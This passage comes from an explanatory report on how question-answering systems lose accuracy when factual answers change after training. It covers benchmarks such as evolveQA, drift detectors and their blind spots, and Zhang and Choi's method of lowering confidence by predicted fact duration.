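Zhang and Choi also tested how much of the increase in calibration error came from questions whose answers had changed, by setting confidence to zero on all of them. Calibration error fell to 0.12 for T5 and 0.17 for DPR, slightly below the 2018 figures. A deployed system could not do this, because it would first have to identify which answers had changed.

The same check shows that some of T5's answers to changed questions were correct by the 2021 gold answers. T5's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.75, which could not have happened if the check had set the confidence of only wrong answers to zero. T5 may have learned a few newer answers, or the 2018 and 2021 annotators may have interpreted some questions differently.

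A typical user would have seen a smaller drop than the halved score, because every question in the test depends on the date, compared with roughly 16.5% of questions in NQ-Open as a whole. If the answers to 49% of that 16.5% changed in three years, about 8% of all answers changed, and a system that started at 36% would fall to about 33%, assuming it was equally accurate on both kinds of question. This is smaller than most of the drops Miller and colleagues found, but the comparison is of little use because the tasks and scoring rules differ and the size of either drop depends on how far the distribution has moved.

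### Answers that changed before training ended

T5 and DPR could hardly have known the new answers. Language models trained more recently have often read both the old answer and the new one, and they still tend to give the old one. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, tested this with a benchmark called evolveQA. They collected dated announcements from three sources: updates to Amazon's cloud service AWS, updates to Microsoft's cloud service Azure, and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. A language model then found facts that differed between announcements and wrote questions about them, such as how many AWS regions support a search product called Kendra. (The answer went from 4 to 5 to 7.)

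For each of 12 models, the gold answer was the latest one published before that model's training data ended, which left between 717 and 922 questions per model. The researchers also wrote about 1,200 control questions on unchanged facts from the same sources. Another language model labelled the open-ended replies as correct, outdated or otherwise wrong, and its labels matched human judgement on about 96% of a sample.

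GPT-5-mini had the highest accuracy on changed facts in all three subject areas:

| Source | Correct (%) | Outdated (%) | Otherwise wrong (%) | Correct on control questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29.6 | 42.9 | 27.4 | 55.4 |
| Azure | 29.5 | 45.3 | 25.3 | 49.8 |
| WHO outbreaks | 50.6 | 30.8 | 18.6 | 71.4 |

Depending on the model, accuracy was 6 to 26 percentage points lower on changed facts than on control questions for AWS, 8 to 31 points lower for the outbreak reports, and up to 27 points lower for Azure. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on Azure's changed facts than on the controls (17.6% against 16.9%), although the paper describes the drop as consistent across all models. Outdated replies outnumbered other errors in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and source. Three of the four exceptions involved Gemma3-4B, the smallest model tested.

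Unlike Zhang and Choi's, these drops don't measure losses over time. The control questions are different questions, so the gap includes any difference in difficulty. The facts had also already changed when training ended, so evolveQA measures how well a model picks the latest of several versions in its training data. A closed-book model would presumably do worse on a fact that changes after training, because the new answer isn't in its training data. The questions are also somewhat noisy. When four authors checked 100 questions, 80% passed all three quality tests, and about 92% of the gold answers were correct.

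The paper's most striking claim is that models often know the current answer even when they write the stale one. Accuracy on changed facts was 22 to 54 points higher when the models could choose from a list. Most of that gain has nothing to do with change, though, because a list of options also helps with facts that never changed. Averaged over the 12 models, multiple choice added:

| Source | Changed facts | Control questions |
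|---|---|---|
| AWS | 43 points | 38 points |
| Azure | 47 points | 35 points |
| WHO outbreaks | 35 points | 22 points |

The extra gain on changed facts is therefore 5 to 13 points. Part of that may come from starting lower, which leaves more room to improve.

Nakshatri and colleagues also looked separately at the questions to which a model had written an outdated answer. When given these as multiple choice, the models picked the current answer 32% of the time for the outbreak reports, 41% for Azure and 45% for AWS. This is better evidence, but some of those choices will be lucky guesses, and not every list of options included the old answer. Accuracy was lower when the old answer was included. On AWS, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51% on those questions, compared with 63% on all multiple-choice questions.

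The Vietnamese benchmark by Phan and Nguyen supports the claim more firmly, because its questions are about a single reform and each model was first tested for knowledge of that reform. At least 20 of the 67 models had this knowledge. When asked plainly about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time, although adding a date to the question could raise this to as much as 100%.

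Newer models still have this problem. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on Bangladeshi customs rules that had since been amended. When the prompt contained the wrong version of a rule, the best accuracy was 26.7%.

### A good memory lowers the ceiling

Unfamiliar questions and stale answers both cause errors, but they can affect confidence differently. A closed-book system trained before the 2026 World Cup final may spread its probability over several players when asked who scored the winning goal. Its low confidence could serve as a warning, although systems are often overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When asked who holds the title, the system gives the stale answer "Argentina" with the same high confidence as before the match, so its confidence provides no warning.

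An output shift removes the most correct answers where the system used to be most accurate. Suppose a system gave 100 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 90 were right, and 100 with 0.2 confidence, of which 20 were right. If half the facts in each group then change and the system gets none of the new answers right, the first group loses 45 correct answers and the second loses 10.

On changed questions alone there is a strict limit. If a question's old and new answers exclude each other, one reply can't match both. So for a fixed set of replies to changed questions,

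old accuracy + new accuracy ≤ 1

and new accuracy is at most 1 minus old accuracy. A system that recalled 90% of the old answers can score at most 10% on the new ones, while one that recalled 40% could in principle score 60%. If a system gives different replies when asked again, the limit applies to its average accuracy.

The weaker system will rarely come close to 60%, because most of its replies matched neither the old answer nor the new one. A closed-book system can match a later answer only by luck or by having learned it early. In evolveQA, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an outdated answer to 54.9% of the AWS questions, so it could have given the current answer to at most 45.1%. It did so for 22.6%.

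The limit depends on the scoring rule and on the kind of change. Scores can exceed it under F1, which gives partial credit. For the population of Hong Kong, "7.2 million" scores 50 against a new gold answer of "7.4 million" because the two share one of their two words. A lenient judge might also accept a reply that gives both answers with their dates. The old answer may still be right if the change only adds a correct answer, as when a product gains a second way to do something. And if the system is retrained or reads newer documents, its replies can change.

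### Does the old score still predict the new one?

For closed-book systems with the same training date, it may. Let c be the share of questions that have changed. If a system is equally accurate on changed and unchanged questions and knows none of the new answers, then

new accuracy = (1 − c) × old accuracy

This is a straight line with a slope below 1, so better systems lose more points. The table assumes that half the test questions have changed.

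| Old accuracy | Ceiling on the changed questions | New accuracy on the whole test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 20% | 20 |
| 60% | 40% | 30% | 30 |
| 90% | 10% | 45% | 45 |

In Miller and colleagues' Amazon test, the better systems generally lost fewer points. Under an output shift, the better systems keep their rank but their lead shrinks, at least when all systems are equally out of date.

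Evidence from other kinds of data is less encouraging. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied tabular data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. With tabular data, a model predicts an outcome, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000, from columns such as age and occupation. They trained 22 kinds of model, each in 200 configurations, on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. They also estimated how much of the accuracy loss came from a change in the outcome for the same inputs, which corresponds to an output shift.

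| Task | Trained on → tested on | Share of loss from output shift | R² of new accuracy on old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Younger → older people | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health coverage | 2010 → 2017 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska → Louisiana | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.19 |
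| Taxi journeys | New York → Bogotá | 100% | 0.51 |

Old accuracy predicted new accuracy well in the two cases where an input shift caused most of the loss, and much less well in the other five. Of those five, the taxi data have the largest share of output shift but the best fit, so that share does not fully explain the difference. R² is also lower when the models' old scores are close together, even if the underlying relation is the same, so it is an imperfect guide. Liu and colleagues created the first case by changing the mix of ages, because they found few natural shifts in their data that were mainly input shifts.

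Some researchers suspect that output shifts are common in tabular data because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions. They expect fewer in language tasks, where the text usually contains most of what a model needs. Questions that don't state a date are an exception, because the missing date can affect the answer.

The missing date has a more uniform effect than missing columns in a table. When an answer changes, the old answer goes stale for every closed-book system trained before the change, so systems trained at the same time should start getting roughly the same questions wrong. Systems trained at different times will not, and a weak system trained last month may beat a strong one trained two years ago on questions whose answers have changed. Old scores should therefore be a better guide for comparing systems with the same training date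 than systems with different dates.

Zhang and Choi's results are compatible with this, but two systems are too few to fit a line and test it. DPR was 1.9 points ahead of T5 when scored against the 2018 answers and 0.3 points (one question) behind when scored against the 2021 answers.

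## How is a change in the questions detected, and what does the detector miss?

The operator of a deployed system rarely has gold answers to recent questions, so a monitor usually works from only the questions and the system's replies. These are enough to detect many input shifts. The monitor can compare recent questions as a group with older ones, or it can assess each question as it arrives and withhold doubtful answers. Neither method can detect an output shift if the questions stay the same.

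### Comparing old questions with new ones

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes four stages that most stream detectors share. The detector selects a window of recent data, reduces each item to a summary, computes a statistic that compares the recent summaries with older ones, and raises an alarm if the statistic passes a threshold.

For questions, the summary is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A two-sample test then checks whether two sets of embeddings could plausibly come from the same distribution. One common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within each set to similarity across the two sets:

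MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two old questions, y and y′ are two new ones, and k is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical embeddings and is close to 0 for distant ones. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 among old questions, 0.32 among new questions and 0.25 between old and new. Then MMD² is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. If the old and new questions were large samples from the same distribution, it would be close to 0.

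Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, turn any such distance into a test by working in batches. Suppose an operator has 5,000 questions from the system's training data, 5,000 other questions from the same period and 5,000 from the past month. The test has four steps:

1. Split each set into 50 batches of 100 questions.
2. Measure the distance from each training batch to one batch of the other old questions. This gives 50 baseline distances.
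3. Measure the distance from each training batch to one batch of recent questions.
4. Subtract each baseline distance from the matching recent one, and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference could be zero.

If the recent batches are 0.02 further away on average and the 50 differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.05/√50, or about 0.007. The average difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. The baseline is necessary because some distances are positive even between two samples from the same distribution. Tan and colleagues tested the method on simulated numbers, so its power to detect changes in real questions is unknown.

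A classifier can also detect a change in the questions. The operator labels old questions 0 and recent questions 1, trains a classifier on part of the data, and tests whether it can tell the rest apart. With equal numbers of old and recent questions, guessing gives 50% accuracy. On 1,000 held-out questions the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so 54% accuracy would be good evidence of a shift. The classifier learns which differences matter, whereas MMD relies on a similarity score chosen beforehand. Neither method can recover information that the embedding has left out. Cobb and Van Looveren warn that summaries taken from the monitored model itself can have this problem, because the model may fail to represent distinctions that were useless in training but matter now.

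### Repeated tests and harmless changes

A monitor repeats its test for as long as the system runs, so false alarms add up. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a daily test on fresh data would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Many detectors instead use overlapping windows, in which most of the data is the same from one test to the next. Cobb and Van Looveren found that a conventional threshold can then produce false alarms orders of magnitude less often than its nominal rate. A threshold this strict also misses shifts that a correctly set one would catch.

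A conformal test martingale avoids the build-up of false alarms. It gives each new item a score and computes the share of scores so far that are lower. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The martingale starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at fair odds that the shares will be uneven. If an alarm is set to go off when the money reaches 20 units, the chance of it ever going off while nothing has changed is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

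Such a monitor can still miss a serious shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports simulations in which the mix of correct labels changed and accuracy fell by more than 10%. When the change came early in deployment, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it. When the change was present from the start, the martingales did not grow at all, because there was no data from before the change for comparison.

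Some alarms are correct but useless. The questions people ask vary between weekdays and weekends and between school terms and holidays, and a test for any difference will detect these changes. Cobb and Van Looveren have proposed a test that lets operators name a context variable, such as the time of day, and ignores differences that the variable explains. With a large sample, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test was highly significant and none of the differences mattered in practice. An operator therefore needs to know how large a shift is and how it affects the system, as well as whether it exists.

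### A year of prompts to chat assistants

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured both on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They used the first message of each English conversation. Many of these messages are requests for stories or other text, so the study covers more than factual questions. They divided the messages in three ways:

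- By time, into 12 consecutive periods that they call months.
- By user group, according to how early a user appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day. An internet address stood in for a user.
- By region, using nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

Shift was measured by comparing 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 later or different ones using MAUVE, an embedding-based score from 0 to 1, where a score near 1 means the two sets are very similar. Random pairs of samples from the whole collection averaged 0.96.

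To measure the effect, they trained two copies of the same language model for each comparison. One learned from the old prompts and the replies to them, and the other, called the oracle, learned from data that matched the test prompts. GPT-4o then chose the better of their two replies to each of 100 test prompts. The table averages the results over three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. (The published rates don't quite add up to 100%.)

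| Prompts differ by | Comparisons of old and new data | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle (%) | Won (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87 | 2 | 9 |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88 | 1 | 9 |

The paper's summary reports large performance drops, with an average loss of 73%. That figure is the share of contests lost to the oracle, not a fall in accuracy, so a model can lose most contests by a small margin and still give useful replies.

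The size of the shift did not predict its effect well. As measured by MAUVE, the shift was smallest between user groups and far larger between regions. But models trained on the wrong user group lost about as often as models trained on the wrong region, and twice as often as models trained on older data.

The study's design probably explains part of this. In the time comparisons, the oracle trained on data from the same early months as the other model, plus later months, so the two models learned from similar prompts. In the other comparisons, they trained on data from different groups or regions. An oracle trained on the user group it was tested on may also have had an unusual advantage, because heavy users sent many near-copies of one template. It could have learned a template in training and then been tested on the same one, even though no prompt appeared in both sets.

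In the time comparisons, the size of the shift was more informative. The measured shift and the loss rate both tended to grow as the time between training and test prompts increased. For example, one model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its contests on prompts from month 7 and won about 30%. Later prompts tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format. A detector would treat this as an input shift, although it is unrelated to whether any fact has changed.

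### Deciding one question at a time

An alarm about the whole stream doesn't identify which questions the system should decline. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied that decision in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, using BERT, a language model they had trained on SQuAD, the Wikipedia benchmark described earlier. Each test had 8,000 questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, which include news and trivia questions. The system received no labels showing which questions came from which source.

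The simplest policy is to abstain when the model's own probability for its answer is low. This works poorly on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions because the model is overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a calibrator, as Zhang and Choi later did. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, with seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another collection, which was never the one used in the test.

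The next table shows the share of questions each policy could answer while keeping its answers at a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairings of the five collections.

| Source of confidence | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with the model also trained on another collection | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
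| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

On a test of 8,000 questions, raising the share answered at 80% accuracy from 48.2% to 56.1% means about 500 more correct answers and 125 more wrong ones. Most of the gain, 5.4 percentage points, comes from adding a calibrator trained on SQuAD alone, and training it on unfamiliar questions as well adds another 2.4. Kamath and colleagues did slightly better without any unfamiliar data by running the model 30 times with random parts switched off and averaging the probabilities. This raised the share to 57.5%, but it takes 30 times as much computing for each question.

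The calibrator predicts errors, whereas an outlier detector finds questions that look unlike the training data. A system that refused every outlier would be too cautious because models get many unfamiliar questions right. The last row of the table shows the result with perfect knowledge, where a system answers every question the model gets right and adds wrong answers until accuracy falls to 80%. That system answers 74.9% of the questions, so the model got 0.8 × 74.9%, or about 60%, of the whole test right. Even if it got the entire SQuAD half right, it must have answered at least about 20% of the unfamiliar half correctly. If it got 80% of the SQuAD half right, the figure for the unfamiliar half was about 40%.

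A perfect outlier detector would have rejected that entire half, so the system would have answered at most 50% of the test. The same policy would hurt the strongest systems in Miller and colleagues' study even more, because they still scored well on the Amazon questions.

A question the model gets wrong need not be an outlier either, as the World Cup question showed. A calibrator trained before the final might even have seen that question with "Argentina" marked correct, and so have learned to give high confidence to the outdated answer.

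### Monitors based on disagreement

The distinction between an outlier and an error also applies to whole streams. Two-sample tests detect differences whether or not they reduce accuracy, but an operator mainly wants to know about the ones that do. Some monitors look for these by checking whether several plausible versions of a model disagree on recent inputs. The idea is that the versions agree on familiar inputs because the training data determines the answers, but may disagree on unfamiliar inputs because the training data may not determine those answers.

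A recent example is D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It has three stages:

1. Training: The model's last layer learns a range of plausible scores for each possible answer instead of a single score. The average gives the model's normal prediction, and random draws from the range give alternative predictions.
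2. Calibration: D3M takes many small samples of familiar inputs. For each sample it makes several sets of alternative predictions, finds the share of inputs on which each set differs from the normal predictions, and records the highest share.
3. Deployment: D3M repeats the calculation on recent inputs and raises an alarm if the result is among the highest values recorded in calibration, for example the top 10%.

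Suppose each sample contains 50 inputs, and the highest share of disagreements exceeded 30% in only a tenth of the calibration samples. If one set of alternative predictions differs from the normal ones on 20 of 50 recent inputs, the share is 40%, above the 30% threshold, so D3M raises an alarm. D3M doesn't need the correct answers or the original training data at this stage.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other monitors on three tasks in which a shift was known to reduce accuracy. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each monitor raised an alarm after processing 50 inputs, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

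| Monitor | Heart disease, new hospitals | Photographs, newly collected | Tissue slides, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier two-sample test | 98 | 4 | 59 |
| MMD with a learned similarity score | 27 | 5 | 69 |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement monitor | 82 | 83 | 96 |
| D3M | 69 | 74 | 99 |

The new photographs were gathered in nearly the same way as the old ones, so the difference was subtle. With only 50 images, the two-sample tests raised alarms no more often than expected by chance, while both disagreement monitors, D3M and Detectron, usually detected the problem. The classifier test did best on the heart data, where D3M's results also varied widely between runs. D3M was generally no more sensitive than Detectron, but Detectron needs the training data and further training during deployment.

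Another test checked whether D3M ignores harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to records from each later half-year. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they changed the mix of ages enough to hurt performance, every monitor detected the shift.

D3M has not had a comparable test on text, and its definition of deterioration requires the input distribution to have changed. It would not help with the World Cup question, because alternative versions of a model trained on data from before the final would all tend to answer "Argentina", and their agreement would not show that the answer is still correct.

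### Why the same questions give no warning

Even the best detector will miss some changed answers if it sees only the questions and the system's replies and confidence. Suppose a minister is still in office in world A but was replaced last week in world B. People ask the same questions equally often in both worlds, and the system, a frozen closed-book model, gives the same replies with the same confidence in both.

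Let D be everything the monitor records: the questions, the replies, the confidences and, if it has access to them, the model's internal calculations. The probability of any particular record is

P(D) = P(questions) × P(replies, confidences and internal calculations | questions)

World A and world B agree on the first factor because people ask the same things. They agree on the second because the model is the same. Neither factor includes the minister's current name. Now let A(D) be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm after recording D. Then

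P(alarm in world B) = Σ P(D) A(D) = P(alarm in world A)

where the sum runs over all possible records. An alarm in world A is a false alarm, and an alarm in world B is a detection. So the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, and a monitor that raises false alarms 5% of the time detects the change 5% of the time. A more sensitive threshold raises both rates equally. Recording more questions doesn't help either, because the two worlds produce the same records however long the monitor runs.

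A false alarm can make a monitor that checks only the questions appear to have detected a changed answer. A monitor that runs an independent test every month with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If a minister left in January and the alarm sounded in June, the operator might think the monitor had detected the change, although the alarm would have been just as likely to sound if the minister had stayed.

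The argument is about one question in two worlds. A system can still learn that answers about ministers go out of date sooner than answers about past tournaments, and methods that predict how long an answer will last rely on this. But such a method would give the same warning about the minister in both worlds.

### What the published evidence shows

Several papers state this limit for unlabelled data in general. Cobb and Van Looveren call a shift purely in P(a|q) "unidentifiable" without new labels. Tan and colleagues say that a detector without labels can find a change in P(q) alone or in both distributions together, but not in P(a|q) alone.

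*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion from the fact that these detectors receive only the inputs. Solozobov cites the paper as confirming the limit through a benchmark, but the benchmark is not the basis for that conclusion. Lukats and colleagues found 61 publications on the subject, identified ten algorithms that they could reproduce reliably, and tested seven of them on 11 real data streams. This would have been a weak test of the limit, since the true times of the changes were known for only one stream. The benchmark is more useful for choosing a detector of input shifts. One of the three detectors the paper recommends, the Discriminative Drift Detector, trains a classifier to tell recent data from older data, as described above.

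Solozobov tested this limit on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. He first changed the recorded outcomes of the loans but left the applicants' data as they were. Four monitors tracked the applicants' data, the model's scores, the uncertainty of its predictions and its confidence, and their readings did not change at all in any period. When he altered the applicants' data instead, an index of the change rose by up to 1.84, and a common rule of thumb treats a value above 0.2 as a shift. The monitors could not have detected the changed outcomes, because none of them uses outcomes. The experiment therefore checks that the software works as expected, but adds no independent evidence for the argument.

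More advanced summaries of the questions have the same limit. DriftLens, which Greco (2025) describes in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real Time*, detects drift from a model's internal representations and did better than earlier detectors in 15 of 17 use cases. In a frozen closed-book model, however, those representations depend only on the question, so they are the same whether or not the correct answer has changed.

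In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) tested a conformal test martingale, a monitor that bets imaginary money that the data have changed. The test used 10,000 pairs of numbers (x, y), followed by 10,000 more with different averages. The monitor scored each pair by how likely y was, given x, under the original distribution. When both averages moved from 0 to 2, the monitor's money grew to more than 10²⁵⁵ units. When the average of x moved to 20 and that of y to 10, a far larger change, the money didn't grow at all.

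The large change went undetected because it left the relation between x and y as it was. In this example, y is on average half of x, and 10 is half of 20. The shift was therefore an input shift, and predictions of y from x remained as good as before. The example shows that a monitor can detect a shift only if the shift affects the score it uses. Despite the name "conformal blindness", it is not evidence that monitors miss changed answers, because this monitor received the correct y every time and the undetected change did no harm.

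Later in 2026, Hallberg Szabadváry proved a general version in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*. If successive items are independent and a shift leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, no martingale based on those scores can detect it. Changed answers are a special case, because a score computed from the question and a frozen model's reply has the same distribution whether or not the minister has been replaced.

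The same paper shows that a confidence monitor can miss a large input shift too. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a simple model to recognise handwritten digits and used its highest probability as the score. He then replaced each digit in the stream with a handwritten letter chosen from the five whose scores were closest to the digit's. The monitor reacted to these letters as it did to ordinary digits, although the model could only name digits. When he used letters without matching their scores, the monitor detected the change quickly. Such close matches would seldom occur by accident, so the experiment mainly shows how someone could evade a monitor. It also suggests that operators should test the questions themselves as well as the system's confidence.

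### When a changed answer leaves a trace

The argument about two worlds relies on people asking the same questions in both, but they often ask different ones when the change makes news. After the World Cup final, for example, some people will have asked how Spain won, and that question contains the new answer. People may also correct a stale reply, which puts the new fact into the conversation.

How easily a monitor detects a change in the questions depends on what it counts. Suppose questions about one minister rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of the total, while the mix of other questions stays the same. The best possible classifier could then tell old questions from new ones with only 50.2% accuracy, and it would take about 250,000 held-out questions to put that accuracy two standard errors above chance. A count of questions that name the minister would show the change far sooner, because in 10,000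 questions it would rise from about 10 to about 50. A monitor for changed facts should therefore track individual people and topics as well as the whole stream. It also has to allow for a mix of questions that is always changing, as it did in the WildChat prompts over a year.

A surge of interest is still weak evidence that an answer has changed, because people also ask about ministers who give a speech, face a scandal or survive a vote. Suppose that a minister is replaced on average once in 200 weeks, and that questions surge in 60% of the weeks when this happens and 5% of other weeks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the minister has been replaced in a week with a surge is

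(0.005 × 0.60) / (0.005 × 0.60 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 6%

In this invented example, the surge in questions raises the probability that the answer has changed from 0.5% to 6%. The answer probably hasn't changed, but the roughly twelvefold increase is a good reason to look it up. A monitor of questions therefore works best as a prompt to check the facts. It will also miss changes that few people ask about, such as the appointment of a new deputy minister.

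If the correct answers change but the questions stay the same, a monitor may still detect the change in a retrieval-based system by comparing the passages the system fetches now with those it fetched before. If nobody has updated the documents, the passages match and the monitor misses the change.

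## How can a changed answer be predicted or detected?

A monitor that has only questions and replies cannot tell whether a minister has left office, so predicting or detecting a changed answer requires outside information. Records of past answers show how long each kind of answer usually lasts, and a system can use them to predict that a stored answer has probably expired. It can do this for every reply without looking anything up, but it will be wrong about facts that change unusually early or late. Detection means checking a current source and finding that the answer has changed, so it covers only the questions somebody has checked.

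### Predicting how long an answer lasts

Zhang and Choi trained BERT to estimate a fact's duration from its wording. They turn each question and answer into a statement, such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", which stayed true for four years. They add the word "lasting" and two blanks to the end, one for a number and one for a unit of time, because BERT was originally trained to fill in blanks. A small network converts BERT's encoding of the blanks into a probability for each of 13 durations in one version, and into a single number in another.

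The training examples came from two indirect sources:

- TimeQA uses dated facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 70 kinds of relation, such as where a person lived. A fact's duration is the time from the start of one answer to the start of the next. This gave 11,708 training examples.
- TimePre consists of sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles that mention a duration, such as a report that a goalkeeper had signed a 12-month contract. This gave 24,089 examples.

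Models trained only on such sources estimated the duration to within three years for 65% of the time-dependent search queries in SituatedQA, compared with 11% for always guessing the average duration. The models' average error was more than eight years, probably because a few long-lasting facts produced very large errors. Three years is also a loose standard when the time gap is three years. If a fact lasts two years and the model predicts four and a half, the estimate counts as close but wrongly implies that the answer is still correct after three years.

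TimeQA was by far the better source for this task. News sentences often describe events that last minutes or days, while most facts in SituatedQA stay true for months to decades.

### Lowering confidence as the gap grows

Zhang and Choi use the predicted durations to reduce the confidence that a system's calibrator has assigned to an answer:

adjusted confidence = c × P(duration ≥ time gap)

Here c is the original confidence. The second factor is a survival probability, the chance that the fact lasts at least as long as the gap. The paper calls it a cumulative distribution function (CDF), but that term normally means the probability of a value at or below a given point.

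Suppose the model gives an answer a 0.3 probability of lasting one year, 0.5 of lasting four years and 0.2 of lasting ten. After a three-year gap, the probability that the answer still holds is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so a confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. After five years, only the ten-year case remains, and confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The version that predicts a single duration leaves confidence unchanged until the gap reaches that duration, then sets it to zero.

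The table shows results for T5 and DPR, trained on 2018 answers and scored on 2021 answers. The "equal reduction" rows are a control in which every confidence is lowered by the same amount (stopping at zero), chosen so that average confidence falls as much as it does under the duration model.

| System | Adjustment | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy above the 2018 threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
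| T5 | None | 0.265 | 0.766 | 27.2 |
| T5 | Equal reduction | 0.180 | 0.757 | 30.5 |
| T5 | Duration model | 0.131 | 0.765 | 29.3 |
| DPR | None | 0.433 | 0.629 | 22.4 |
| DPR | Equal reduction | 0.259 | 0.627 | 25.6 |
| DPR | Duration model | 0.235 | 0.654 | 43.5 |

The duration model cut calibration error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, though the paper's introduction gives the range as 50–60%. Lowering confidence equally for all facts achieved most of this improvement (63% for T5 and 88% for DPR). The remaining reductions in calibration error, 0.049 for T5 and 0.024 for DPR, are the apparent benefit of treating facts differently.

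Even that remainder may be too high, because the control subtracts from the confidences while the duration model multiplies them. For example, if two groups of answers have accurate confidences of 0.9 and 0.2, and half the facts in each group change, the right confidences become 0.45 and 0.10. Multiplying both by 0.5 gives these values without any knowledge of individual facts. Subtracting 0.275 from both, which is the same average reduction, gives 0.625 and −0.075, so both are wrong and one is below zero. A control that multiplied every confidence by the same number would better show how much the individual estimates help, but Zhang and Choi did not run one.

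Adjusting T5's confidences brought them closer to its true accuracy but did not help separate right answers from wrong ones, as AUROC went from 0.766 to 0.765. The DPR results show more sign of a gain specific to individual facts. AUROC rose by 0.025, and accuracy above the abstention threshold nearly doubled to 43.5%, though the target was 55%. The 43.5% is higher than the 38.7% reached when the researchers set confidence to zero for exactly the answers that had changed. Adjusting by duration can beat perfect knowledge of the changes only by also lowering confidence in answers that were wrong from the start, so chance may have helped.

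DPR also remained far too confident after the adjustment. Its accuracy was 17%, and its average confidence was probably about 60% before the duration model lowered it by 21 percentage points. The remaining gap of about 22 points accounts for nearly all the remaining calibration error. Some of this overconfidence was already present in 2018, and no estimate of fact duration should be expected to remove that part.

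The single-number version estimated durations with smaller average error but did worse on calibration. It still reduced calibration error, to 0.185 for T5 and 0.268 for DPR, but it lowered AUROC for both. Spreading probability over several durations keeps one bad estimate from reducing an answer's confidence to zero.

### How old was the answer already?

The formula measures duration from the training date, as if every answer had begun on that day. Argentina won the World Cup in December 2022. A model trained in June 2026 might correctly predict that champions keep the title for about four years, but by August only two months have passed since training, so the formula would barely lower the model's confidence in "Argentina". Counting from 2022 would have shown that the title was due to change hands.

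Zhang and Choi acknowledge this simplification. One of their examples is a question about Iceland's last volcanic eruption. In 2018, the answer was 2010. The model predicted that this answer would last ten years, well beyond the three-year gap. But those ten years, counted from 2010, ended before the answer changed in 2021.

If an answer is already a years old on the training date, the right factor for a time gap of g years is

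P(duration ≥ a + g) / P(duration > a)

The next table applies this to the earlier example, with durations of one, four and ten years, a gap of three years and an original confidence of 0.8.

| Age on the training date | Chance of lasting three more years | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | 70% | 0.56 |
| 2 years | 29% | 0.23 |
| 5 years | 100% | 0.80 |
| Unknown, with a random training date | 44% | 0.35 |

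A two-year-old answer can't be the one-year case. To stay correct for three more years, it must last five years in total, which is possible only in the ten-year case. A five-year-old answer must be the ten-year case, so it will stay correct for three more years. The last row uses the earlier formula for a training date that falls at a random point.

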